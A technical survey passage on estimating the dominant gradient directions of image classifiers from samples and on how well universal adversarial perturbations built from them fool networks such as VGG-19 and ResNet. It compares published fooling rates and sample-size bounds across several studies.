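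Liu and colleagues' supporting measurements concern another kind of rank. They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix of pixel changes and compute its singular values. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, keeping only the largest 20 percent of the singular values raised the median L2 length of the perturbations over 1,000 images from 2.27 to 2.44. Low rank in this sense describes the pattern within one perturbation, so a set of low-rank perturbations can still span the entire input space. For example, single-pixel changes together span it, although each has rank one.

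## How well the directions can be estimated from samples

The theorems so far concern the exact matrix C, which averages over the whole input distribution. Researchers studying a real network must average over a sample instead, and the leading eigenvectors of that sample average may point in different directions from those of C.

### From gradients to eigenvectors

Draw M inputs independently from the distribution, compute the gradient at each by backpropagation, and average the outer products:

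Ĉ = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ

For photographs, Ĉ is too large to write out, but Russi's method doesn't require it. The method stacks the gradients as the columns of an n × M matrix G, so that Ĉ = GGᵀ/M. The left singular vectors of G are the eigenvectors of Ĉ, and the squared singular values of G, divided by M, are the eigenvalues. For a thousand colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, G has about 150 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

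Since G has only M columns, Ĉ has at most M non-zero eigenvalues, which makes any small sample look low-dimensional. If all gradients had length one and pointed in random directions in 150,528 dimensions, every eigenvalue of C would be 1/150,528. A hundred such gradients would be nearly perpendicular to one another, so Ĉ would have a hundred eigenvalues of about 0.01 and the rest would be zero. The hundred eigenvectors would capture the sampled gradients completely, but on average only 0.07 percent of the squared length of a new one. The bias is always towards overstating the share captured, because the eigenvectors of Ĉ are fitted to the sample. The share s of the eigenvalue sum, on which the guaranteed fooling rates depend, should therefore be measured on gradients that were not used in the estimate.

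With very large samples, even G takes too much memory. Cui and colleagues use a method called frequent directions, which keeps only a fixed number k of columns. It starts with k gradients, computes their singular value decomposition, and subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all k squared singular values. This sets one column to zero, and the next gradient replaces it. For 10,000 photographs and k = 50, the method reduces storage from 1.5 billion numbers to 7.5 million.

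Together, the subtractions lower the estimate along any direction by at most 1/k of the sum of Ĉ's eigenvalues, or 2 percent of that sum for k = 50. This is because subtracting an amount t from k squared singular values lowers their sum by kt, and the total removed cannot exceed the sum of all the squared gradient lengths. The loss hardly affects the estimate of a dominant eigenvalue, but it can reduce the estimate of a small one to zero.

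An attacker who can only query the network's outputs has no gradients, but can approximate the slope of f along a line by evaluating f at two nearby points on it, however many variables f has. Constantine (2015, *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching*) estimates the subspace from such slopes, taken along a new set of random directions at each input. In a test with 100 variables and 300 sampled inputs, the error fell sharply only with more than 50 random directions per input. If photographs also needed half as many directions as variables, a photograph with about 150,000 variables would require about 75,000 queries.

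### The role of the eigenvalue gap

Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, work out how many gradients are enough. They assume that no gradient is longer than some L. To estimate the eigenvalue λₖ with a relative error of at most ε, with high probability, it is enough to have M of the order of

(L²/λ₁) · (λ₁/λₖ)² · (ln n)/ε².

Small eigenvalues take more gradient samples to estimate than large ones. If λₖ is a tenth of λ₁, the formula gives a hundred times as many gradients for λₖ as for λ₁.

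For the subspace, they measure the error by the sine of the largest angle θ between the true and the estimated subspace. Let ‖Ĉ − C‖ be the largest error that Ĉ makes in the mean squared slope along any direction. If this is at most ελ₁, and ε is at most a fifth of (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/λ₁, then

sin θ ≤ 4ελ₁/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁).

The bound on the angle between the estimated and true subspaces is proportional to the error tolerance ε divided by the eigenvalue gap. If the gap is halved, ε must also be halved to guarantee the same angle. For small ε, the number of gradients sufficient for that guarantee grows as 1/ε², so halving the gap quadruples it.

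When two eigenvalues are close, a small sampling error can turn the estimated eigenvectors by a large angle. For example, let C = diag(1 + g, 1), where g is the gap between the eigenvalues, and suppose sampling error adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector then turns by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 0.02/g. This angle is about 3 degrees for g = 0.2, 22.5 degrees for g = 0.02, and 45 degrees for g = 0, although neither estimated eigenvalue is off by more than 0.01.

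A larger subspace can therefore be easier to estimate than a smaller one inside it. Constantine and Gleich tested this with 28 gradients on quadratic functions of ten variables, for which they knew the exact answer. When the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the third, they estimated the three-dimensional subspace more accurately than the one- and two-dimensional ones. They therefore advise choosing the dimension at the largest gap. The usual method in principal component analysis, keeping enough eigenvectors to reach a fixed share of the eigenvalue sum, can give a dimension at which the subspace is unstable.

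In practice nobody knows L or the true eigenvalues, so Constantine and Gleich add a bootstrap check. They draw M gradients at random with replacement from the original M, recompute the eigenvalues and the subspace, and repeat this between 100 and 10,000 times. The range of each eigenvalue over the repetitions gives an interval, and a clear space between two neighbouring intervals is evidence of a real gap between the eigenvalues. The distances between the original subspace and the recomputed ones show how stable the estimate is, with values close to 1 indicating a poor estimate. On a model with 100 variables from a differential equation, the first eigenvalue was well separated from the second, and a sample five times as large narrowed the intervals. The true subspace was unknown, so this test shows only that the estimate was stable.

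Constantine and Gleich point out that the bootstrap reuses the same M gradients, so it cannot reveal whether those gradients come from an unrepresentative part of the input space.

### Bounds without the number of pixels

The factor ln n in these results comes from the method of proof. Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, replace n with the intrinsic dimension D = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/λ₁. This is 1 if a single eigenvalue makes up the whole sum and n if all the eigenvalues are equal. They also give every constant. If ε is less than a quarter of (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/λ₁ and

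M ≥ (8/(3ε²)) · (L²/λ₁) · ln(4D/δ),

then the bound on sin θ above holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of pixels no longer appears, but the ratio L²/λ₁ can still be large. L² is at least the mean squared gradient length, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, so L²/λ₁ is at least D. The ratio equals 1 only if almost all gradients have the same length and lie along the same line.

Lam, Zahm and colleagues (2018), in *Multifidelity Dimension Reduction via Active Subspaces*, separate two reasons this ratio can be large. The ratio L²/λ₁ equals qD, where q is the largest squared gradient length divided by the mean squared length. Their bound on the number of gradients needed is roughly proportional to qD ln(D)/ε². A network can therefore need many gradients because it is sensitive to many directions (large D) or because a few of its gradients are much longer than the rest (large q).

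Suppose, as a favourable example, that all gradients have length one, λ₁ is 0.2, and the gap after it is 0.1. The formula of Holodnak and colleagues then requires about 20,500 gradients to find the top eigenvector to within 30 degrees with 95 percent probability.

Actual errors can be smaller than the bounds. Lam and colleagues measured them on a function of 100 variables with a single active direction, where ten gradients gave an average error in Ĉ of 23 percent of λ₁. In a model of a wrench with 2,197 variables, 21 gradients gave an error of 40 percent, compared with a reference computed from 10,000 gradients. Such an error may be tolerable for ranking the largest eigenvalues, but the angle theorem applies only if the error is below a quarter of the gap. Since the gap is never larger than λ₁, the error must be below 25 percent of λ₁.

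Lam and colleagues also show that, whether or not there is a gap, the r eigenvectors of Ĉ capture a mean squared gradient length within 2r‖Ĉ − C‖ of the best possible, λ₁ + … + λᵣ. In the two-dimensional example with g = 0.02, the estimated eigenvector is off by 22.5 degrees, but the mean squared slope along it is 1.017, compared with a maximum of 1.02. An attacker therefore loses almost nothing by using it, but the error matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which directions the network is sensitive to, because another sample of the same size could give a quite different eigenvector.

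### When a few dozen images are enough

Kamath and colleagues prove how many inputs are enough to estimate the top eigenvector of their matrix of normalised perturbations. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is λ and the second is smaller by at least γλ. Then, for any ε below γ, on the order of (ln n)/(λε²) independent inputs are enough to estimate the top eigenvector to within a distance ε/γ with constant probability.

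The proof first bounds the error in the averaged matrix, which requires that no vector in the sample is much longer than usual. Normalised perturbations meet this condition because they all have length one. The proof then applies the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how eigenvectors move when a matrix changes, which bounds the error in the eigenvector by dividing the matrix error by the gap. This bound holds only up to the eigenvector's sign, which the published statement doesn't mention.

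With λ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 150,528 pixel values, the formula gives about 6,000 samples, times an unspecified constant. Kamath and colleagues needed far fewer. For three networks tested on ImageNet photographs, eigenvectors computed from 64 images had fooling rates about as high as those from 128 or 1,024. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, 100 images did about as well as 10,000.

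These comparisons are good evidence that a small sample can produce a usable attack, but weaker evidence that it finds the top eigenvector, because Kamath and colleagues compared fooling rates and did not report the angles between the vectors. Two vectors that point in very different directions can fool a network equally often. Cui and colleagues found that the fooling rate on new images rose with sample size. They used 100 images for attacks on one class and 200 for attacks on all classes.

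### The rule of thumb

Ji and colleagues use a rule that goes back to Constantine and Gleich:

M = αβ ln n,

where α is a safety factor between 2 and 10 and β is the number of eigenvalues to be examined, which should exceed r + 1. For a digit of 784 pixels, with α = β = 10, this gives 100 × 6.66, or 667 gradients. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with α = 10 and β = 3, it gives 30 × 11.92, or about 360. The photograph has 192 times as many inputs as the digit, but the logarithm does not even double.

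The rule gives such a small number because it keeps only ln n from the original formula and replaces three other quantities (L²/λ₁, the ratio of the eigenvalues, and the permitted error) with a single factor of at most 10. In the favourable example above, 360 gradients guarantee an error in Ĉ of at most 44 percent of λ₁, but the angle theorem applies only if the error is below 12.5 percent. The rule may still work in that example because the bounds are pessimistic, but no theorem guarantees it. Constantine and Gleich's test used nearly three gradients per variable, whereas 360 gradients for a photograph is one for every 418 variables.

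Deep networks may violate the assumptions behind the rule in several ways. The assumption of bounded gradients is the least problematic. Cui and colleagues prove that the loss of a network built from the usual layers has a finite L, but their bound is a product of one constant per layer and can be far larger than any gradient that occurs. The unevenness of the gradient lengths determines the sample size, and it can be extreme for a classifier's loss.

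Whether there is a clear gap depends on the network, and the eigenvalues may decline smoothly with no obvious place to cut. Several crops of one photograph, or neighbouring frames of a video, are closer to one independent input than to many. The inputs must also come from the distribution that C averages over. A network is usually more confident on its training images than on new ones, so loss gradients at training images can give a different matrix from gradients at new images.

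### How confidence shrinks the sample

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss weights each input in C by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. An input with p = 0.5 therefore counts (0.5/0.001)² = 250,000 times as much as one with p = 0.999 and the same logit gradient.

Suppose that 99 percent of the inputs have p = 0.999, the other 1 percent have p = 0.5, and all the logit gradients have the same length. The uncertain 1 percent then account for 99.96 percent of the eigenvalue sum. A sample of a thousand inputs contains about ten of them, so Ĉ has about ten non-negligible eigenvalues, even if the network is sensitive to many more directions. Lam and colleagues' ratio q is about 100, so their bound requires about 100 times as many gradients as it would if the gradients used to form Ĉ all had the same length.

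A sample of 100 inputs would contain no uncertain input 37 percent of the time. Every bootstrap resample would then lack uncertain inputs too, so the estimated subspace might appear stable even if it misses the directions that dominate C.

Dividing each gradient by its length solves this problem for two classes, because the factor 1 − p cancels. Every input then counts equally, and q is 1. With more classes, the gradient of the loss is a sum of the gradients of the logit differences, weighted by the probabilities of the incorrect classes. Normalising changes the length of this sum but not its direction, which still depends mostly on the most likely incorrect classes. An attacker would often target those classes anyway.

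Normalising discards the true length of the logit gradient, which is needed to estimate the margin. It also fails when the computed gradient is exactly zero. This happens in single-precision arithmetic once the correct logit leads by more than about 17, because p then rounds to 1.

Differentiating the logit difference F directly avoids both problems. Its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and the gradient's length retains the information about margins. This method requires choosing a rival class for each input, such as the one with the second-highest logit. Some logit gradients may also be much longer than others, so q should still be computed. This takes one line of code once the gradients are available.

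### Measured spectra

Cui and colleagues published spectra for the hidden layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For a given layer, they computed the gradient matrix of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs and counted how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach a chosen share of the eigenvalue sum. They call this count the number of active neurons, although each corresponding eigenvector is a combination of many neurons. For the 19-layer network VGG-19, the singular values fell almost exponentially.

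| Layer of VGG-19 | Outputs | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

The counts Cui and colleagues report are somewhat too low for their stated threshold, which is 95 percent of the eigenvalue sum. Their formula for the estimate compares the square root of the share with 0.95, so a share of 0.95², or about 90 percent, satisfies it. Their other figures agree with this lower threshold. In layer 7, the first 25 eigenvectors account for 85 percent of the sum and the first 50 for 94 percent, so the reported 36 cannot reach 95 percent. Under the stated definition, the count for layer 7 is between 50 and 75, which is still far below 16,384.

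The eigenvalues declined more slowly in ResNet-110, a much deeper network, so 50 eigenvectors left out a larger share of the sum. Cui and colleagues suggest that its architecture explains this. Each block adds its result to its own input, so the block's derivative is the identity matrix plus another matrix and is less likely to have low rank. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The comparison shows that a fast decline in one network doesn't guarantee one in another.

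These numbers all describe gradients at hidden layers, not at the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient at the hidden layer and J is the matrix of derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. Because the early layers are nonlinear, J changes from image to image, so gradients that share a 36-dimensional subspace at layer 7 can span many more dimensions in pixel space. If the early layers were linear, J would be the same for every image, and the pixel gradients would span at most 36 dimensions.

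The rapid decline in the eigenvalues may also be partly due to the use of the loss. VGG-19 classified 93 percent of the test images correctly, and if it was confident on most of the sampled images, a few uncertain ones may have supplied much of the eigenvalue sum. Computing spectra for normalised gradients or logit differences at the same layers would show how large this effect is.

### Comparing two halves of the sample

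A simple test that needs no bounds and no knowledge of L is to split the sampled inputs at random into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together, and compute the r leading eigenvectors from each half. If these eigenvectors form the columns of two matrices, A and B, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the r angles between the two subspaces. If the smallest cosine is close to 1, the two halves give nearly the same subspace. If one cosine is low and the others are high, the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues are probably nearly equal, and a different r may give a stable result.

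For a single eigenvector, the cosine between the two halves' estimates also gives a rough idea of the error. If each estimate has cosine c with the true eigenvector and the errors of the two halves are unrelated, the cosine between the estimates is about c², because the errors are almost perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. A cosine of 0.64 between the estimates thus suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.8 with the true eigenvector, an error of 37 degrees. The full sample's estimate should be closer. For comparison, two random directions in the space of 224 by 224 colour photographs have a typical cosine of about 0.003.

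The two halves of a split sample share no gradients, whereas a bootstrap resample contains about 63 percent of the original gradients. A subspace that depends on a few inputs about which the classifier is uncertain will therefore usually differ between the halves. Neither method can detect that a kind of input is missing from the whole sample.

It also helps to measure how much of the squared gradient length in one half the other half's eigenvectors capture. If they capture almost as much as that half's own eigenvectors but the angles are large, the subspace is good enough for an attack, but its individual directions depend on which samples were drawn. If the captured share also drops sharply, the sample is too small to give a usable subspace or reliable individual directions.

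## Attacks that use one shared direction

A stable eigenvector is not necessarily a good attack. The direct test is its fooling rate on new images, which only a few experiments have measured for eigenvectors computed from the classifier's own loss or logits. Other experiments used closely related vectors, and comparing the two sets of results gives an idea of how much lower the fooling rate is when an attacker relies on the top eigenvector.

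### Universal perturbations and boundary normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a shared perturbation v one image at a time instead of starting from averaged gradients. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of training images. For each image x, if the network still gives x + v the same label as x, the algorithm finds the shortest step that takes x + v to the decision boundary and adds that step to v. If v is then longer than a set limit, the algorithm shortens it. After several passes, v fools the network on most of the sample. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class on average, and limited v to an L2 length of 2,000, about 4 percent of the average length of an image. On six networks, the resulting vectors fooled between 82 and 90 percent of 50,000 new images.

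The earlier result that a fixed vector fools at most half of the inputs of a balanced linear problem applies to two classes, so these higher rates do not contradict it. With more classes, a vector that raises one logit far enough sends every input to the same class, and only inputs already in that class keep their labels. This would give a fooling rate of 90 percent for ten balanced classes and 99.9 percent for a thousand. Similarly, on the network GoogLeNet, the perturbation moved most images into a small number of dominant labels. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes related work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the logits of a perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and only weakly with those of the clean image. The network seems to respond to the perturbation as a strong feature in its own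 right.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained why universal perturbations exist by examining the decision boundary near different images. The shortest perturbation from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient of the logit difference at that point. Scaling these boundary normals to unit length and stacking them gives a matrix whose singular vectors are the eigenvectors of a normalised gradient matrix, with the gradients taken at points on the boundary instead of at the images. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the normals share a few directions.

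They observed that the normals of deep networks lie roughly in a subspace. In the later *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, however, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) add that this subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. If the boundaries were flat, their bound on the length of a universal perturbation would grow with the square root of that dimension, making it too large to explain the small perturbations they had found. They attribute the difference to curvature that many images share.

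### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced the search through images with a single optimisation problem. They choose a hidden layer and write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels. They then look for the vector v that maximises

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q, with ‖v‖_p = 1,

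where the sum runs over a small sample of images. If the layer had a single output f, and p and q were both 2, the sum would be Σⱼ(∇f(xⱼ)ᵀv)² = M vᵀĈv, and the solution would be the top eigenvector of Ĉ. For a whole layer with p = q = 2, it is the top eigenvector of the sum of the gradient matrices of all the layer's outputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used p = ∞ and q = 10, so their vectors are not eigenvectors, but they rest on the same first-order argument. Their method also uses neither labels nor a loss, so images that the network classifies confidently do not drop out of the average.

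With 64 images and each pixel changed by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the best layer gave fooling rates of 52 percent on VGG-16, 60 percent on VGG-19 and 44 percent on ResNet-50. Using only 16 images still gave 56 percent on VGG-19. In the researchers' tests, the earlier universal algorithm reached roughly 20 percent with 128 images.

Layers near the input worked best, and the vectors computed from them looked like patterns of edges. A large singular value did not guarantee a high fooling rate. On VGG-16, the best layer had a singular value of 1,166, while a later layer with a value of 6,283 had a fooling rate of 50 percent. This comparison is loose because the outputs of different layers have different scales.

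### The recursive attack of Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues used the gradient matrix of the loss itself. In each round, their algorithm sets aside the training images on which the current v fools the classifier. It shifts the remaining images by v and computes the top eigenvector of C at the shifted images. It then tries a step in both directions along this eigenvector, starting with a long step and shortening it until the fooling rate rises. If v becomes too long, the algorithm scales it back to the permitted length. It stops after too many rounds without a successful step.

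Recomputing C helps because the loss is nonlinear, which is the reason Cui and colleagues give for not relying on the first eigenvector, and because the images in the average change. The first eigenvector mostly reflects images that the network classifies with low confidence, which are often close to the boundary. Once v has fooled these images, they are dropped from the sample, and the next eigenvector is determined by images classified with higher confidence. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) on 95 percent of inputs and (0, 3) on the rest, a first step that fooled the 95 percent would leave only the other 5 percent, so the second round would find the direction (0, 1), which the first eigenvector missed.

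The final vector is therefore a sum of eigenvectors of several matrices, and the algorithm accepts each step only if it raises the fooling rate. This vector need not lie in the active subspace of the original C. Cui and colleagues' tables don't include the fooling rate for the first eigenvector alone, which would test the original idea most directly.

The attack was tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It was also tested on CIFAR-10, with VGG-19, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All perturbations in the following table have an L2 length of 10, and the rates are averages over ten runs with different training samples.

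| Test images | Recursive attack | Earlier universal algorithm | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 98.0% | 91.3% | 3.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all 10 classes | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 84.5% | 57.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all 10 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 92.1% | 84.3% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

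The comparison with random vectors is the best evidence that the direction matters. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the recursive attack's fooling rate was about 60 percentage points higher than that of a random vector of the same length. The rates for single classes also support the argument for averaging within a class. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack fooled the classifier on nearly all the trouser images, but on only about three quarters of the images from all classes.

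The comparison with the earlier universal algorithm is less clear. Cui and colleagues capped that algorithm at ten iterations because the original setting, which has no limit, took too long. Stopping early may account for some of its shortfall. The older algorithm also needs many images to do well, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments it had no more than 200. The recursive attack was certainly faster, taking 1.4 seconds on all of Fashion-MNIST against 59 for the capped algorithm. The table is good evidence that the recursive attack is better when images and computing time are scarce, but it does not establish that eigenvectors lead to a stronger universal perturbation than the older algorithm could find with 10,000 images and no cap.

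The perturbations may also have been large, but Cui and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a vector of length 10 spread evenly over an image changes each of the 784 values in Fashion-MNIST by 0.36 and each of the 3,072 values in CIFAR by 0.18. If the researchers standardised the images first, the changes were smaller. In either case, a random vector changed more than half of the labels on CIFAR-100, so the attack's 83.5 percent there includes many images whose labels almost any perturbation of that length would have changed.

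The recursive attack also seems to overfit. On all classes of CIFAR-10, it fooled 86.5 percent of the images used to compute it but only 74.9 percent of the test images. Random vectors, which cannot overfit, fooled 10.2 percent of the training images and 17.0 percent of the test images, probably because the network was more confident on the training images. If so, the attack overfits more than the drop from 86.5 to 74.9 percent suggests.

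### The top gradient direction alone

Kamath and colleagues tested a simpler attack, which is not in the tables of Cui and colleagues. They computed the normalised gradient matrix from the loss gradients at 64 ImageNet photographs and used its top eigenvector directly as a universal perturbation. Scaled to 4 percent of the average image length, the perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 12 percent of images, VGG-19 on 13 percent and ResNet-50 on 10 percent. At 14 percent of the average length, the rates were 34, 38 and 28 percent.

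The choice of perturbations for the matrix made little difference. At the larger length, DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to the boundary, gave 29 to 37 percent, and the signs of the gradient's entries gave 24 to 31 percent. The older universal algorithm, run on the same 64 images and rescaled to the same length, gave 28 to 36 percent. With few images, the top gradient direction is therefore about as good as a much more complicated search. Kamath and colleagues did not test random vectors, so it is hard to know how much of the 10 to 13 percent at the smaller length comes from the direction.

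Kamath and colleagues' table also includes fooling rates copied from Khrulkov and Oseledets, who used a different norm. Khrulkov and Oseledets limited the largest pixel change to 10, which is 4 percent of 250, the average largest pixel value. Kamath and colleagues treat this limit as comparable to an L2 length of 4 percent, but it allows a much longer vector. With p = ∞, the Khrulkov and Oseledets method keeps only the sign of each entry, so practically every pixel value changes by the full 10. Over 150,528 values, the L2 length is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is nearly 8 percent of the average image length of 50,000.

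A second problem with the units is that Kamath and colleagues report pixel values from 0 to 1 and an average image length of 450. Both cannot be true, because a 224 by 224 photograph with every value equal to 1 has length 388. The figure of 450 does fit images after the usual standardisation for these networks, which subtracts the mean colour and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the images were standardised this way, the three perturbation lengths of 18, 32 and 64 would correspond to about 1,000, 1,800 and 3,700 on the scale from 0 to 255. A 4 percent perturbation in Kamath and colleagues would then be about half as long as a 4 percent perturbation in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The results for VGG-19, with all lengths on the same scale, are as follows.

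| Vector | Images used | L2 length | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gradient direction | 64 | about 1,000 | 13% |
| Top gradient direction | 64 | about 1,800 | 21% |
| Universal algorithm, run by Kamath and colleagues | 64 | about 1,800 | 19% |
| Universal algorithm, original | 10,000 | 2,000 | 84.5% |
| Top gradient direction | 64 | about 3,700 | 38% |
| Hidden-layer singular vector | 64 | about 3,880 | 60% |

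At a length near 3,800, the hidden-layer vector fools many more images than the top gradient direction, although both are computed from 64 images. This may be partly because Khrulkov and Oseledets chose the layer by comparing fooling rates, and partly because their vector changes every pixel equally.

The number of images seems to matter even more. The universal algorithm fooled 19 percent of images when given 64 and 84.5 percent when given 10,000. The two runs used different software and slightly different lengths, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar trend in their own experiments. On GoogLeNet, the fooling rate was a little over 30 percent with 500 images and about 80 percent with 10,000.

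Using more than 64 images to estimate the top gradient direction does not improve it, so its low fooling rate is probably not due to a poor estimate. Much better shared directions for fooling VGG-19 exist, but the averaged gradients at unperturbed images do not rank them first.

Dohmatob and colleagues ran a similar test on two-class problems. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 8. They also used two-layer networks on simulated data, either untrained or with only the last layer trained. They scaled the gradients at 1,000 examples to length one, computed a top eigenvector from them, and used it to perturb a separate test set. For each model, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the length of the perturbation. They plot these rates but don't give the numbers.

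This problem was easier than ImageNet because they counted only inputs that started on one side of the boundary, so the same sign of the eigenvector could suit most of them. But they also made it harder by subtracting the mean gradient before computing the eigenvector, and the uncentred eigenvector might have done better.

### How much one direction misses

The universal perturbations give a lower limit on how many images are vulnerable, because an attacker who may choose a new perturbation for every image can always choose the universal one. On VGG-19, that limit is 84.5 percent of images for perturbations of length 2,000. The top gradient direction fools 21 percent at a length of about 1,800, so it misses roughly three quarters of the images that are vulnerable at about that size. On VGG-16, where the corresponding rates are 90 and 19 percent, it misses nearly four fifths. Neither Cui and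 colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues ran an attack fitted to each image at the same length, which would show directly how many images were vulnerable.

The real gap is probably larger, because attacks fitted to each image can do better than a universal perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds on more than 98.6 percent of ImageNet images. They do not give the length of its perturbations, so the figure cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

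The first-order theory predicts such a gap when gradients differ from image to image. In the earlier example, the top eigenvalue is a tenth of the sum of all the eigenvalues, so a shared step has to be about three times as long as steps fitted to each image to have the same root-mean-square effect. Even then, the shared step may have the wrong sign for some images.

The recursive attack left 27 percent of the Fashion-MNIST test images with their original labels. It is unknown how many of these would change label under a perturbation of length 10 in a different direction, and how many would keep their label under any perturbation of that length.

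### Newer networks

VGG-16 and VGG-19 are old designs, and later networks are mostly harder to fool with one vector. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, repeated the hidden-layer attack on nine other networks, using 256 images and the same limit of 10 on the change to each pixel. They searched for the best layer and value of q for each network. The attack fooled ResNet-101 on 50 percent of images and four other convolutional networks on 34 to 36 percent. It fooled two vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them together, on 26 percent (ViT) and 31 percent (DeiT). The lowest rate was 13 percent, on EfficientNet-B3. None of the nine reached the 60 percent that Khrulkov and Oseledets reported for VGG-19.

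They found that layers near the input again gave the best attacks. For most of the networks, a low value of q worked better than a high one, the opposite of the earlier result on VGG-19. At q = 2 the objective becomes a quadratic form in a gradient matrix, so the eigenvector version of the attack may lose less effectiveness on these networks than it would on VGG-19.

The vision transformers are still vulnerable to other shared perturbations. Kuvshinova and colleagues also designed an attack that changes only 5 percent of the pixels, but by up to the full range of values. It fooled ViT on 52.5 percent of images, and ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 on almost 95 percent. Its perturbations are at least three times as long in the L2 norm as those of the original attack, so the higher rates do not mean that its directions are better. On ViT, the changed pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the boundaries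 between patches. The vulnerable direction seems to come from how the network divides the image, and would presumably change with a different patch size.

### More than one shared direction

A network can have several good universal perturbations that point in different directions. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on GoogLeNet five times, changing only the order of the images, the cosine between any two of the resulting perturbations was at most 0.1. No single eigenvector can be close to all five. If the cosines are also no lower than −0.1, the squared cosines between any line and the five perturbations add up to at most 1.4, so the line captures on average at most 28 percent of a perturbation's squared length.

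They also tried to remove the vulnerability by retraining. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with probability one half. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7 to 76.2 percent, so the retrained network could still be fooled on most images. Jetley and colleagues, whose work the 2021 survey also describes, offer a possible reason. They found that networks are vulnerable along the same image directions they use to classify accurately, so a network cannot stop responding to those directions without losing accuracy.

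A high fooling rate for one vector is weak evidence about the active subspace as a whole. The first eigenvector of C would have the same fooling rate whether the five GoogLeNet vectors lay within the span of the first fifty eigenvectors or mostly outside it. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could take perturbations found without using C, keep only the part of each that lies in the active subspace, and add that part to the images. If the labels still change, the part inside the subspace is enough for the attack to work. The experimenter should also test the part outside the subspace, scaled to the same length, because it may change the labels too.

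## Studies around a single input

A shared direction fails to fool the network on most of the vulnerable images, at least partly because the gradient differs from one image to the next. A map for a single image only has to describe the network near that image, where the network is often much simpler.

### Why one input is easier than many

In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off at a given input. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches, the network is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so each logit has a constant gradient. If noisy copies of an image all stay in its region, the gradient matrix of a logit difference has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points straight at the boundary. Gradients differ between regions, and Dohmatob and colleagues point out that the number of regions can grow as 2ᴺ in a network with N hidden units. A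 map shared across regions may therefore need many more directions.

The map's drawback is that it applies to only one image. Ji and colleagues computed 667 gradients per image, so mapping 10,000 images at that rate would take about 6.7 million gradients. Projected gradient descent with 40 steps needs 40 gradients per image and returns a ready-to-use perturbation. A local active subspace is therefore more useful for explaining attacks than for carrying them out. Unlike a universal perturbation, it cannot be prepared for an unseen image.

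### Random noise around a handwritten digit

Ji and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with four hidden layers on the MNIST handwritten digits, and it classified 98.86 percent of the test images correctly. They replaced ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, so that the gradient exists everywhere. They added independent Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels and truncated it to keep the pixel values between 0 and 255. The function f was the score for the digit the network predicted on the clean image, even if the noise changed the prediction.

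The researchers also plotted f against the noise component along the first eigenvector for the example image that had one active direction at standard deviations of 20 and 30 and two at 50. The points lay close to a slightly curved line at 20 and 30 but scattered noticeably at 50. The researchers report one active direction and a nearly linear response for most test images at moderate noise.

They checked this on 1,000 images with noise of standard deviation 20. For each image, a quadratic in the single active variable gave almost the same mean and spread of the score as 50,000 direct evaluations of the network. The comparison left out images whose highest score was 0.9 or more, because those scores hardly varied. An attacker has to change these images the most.

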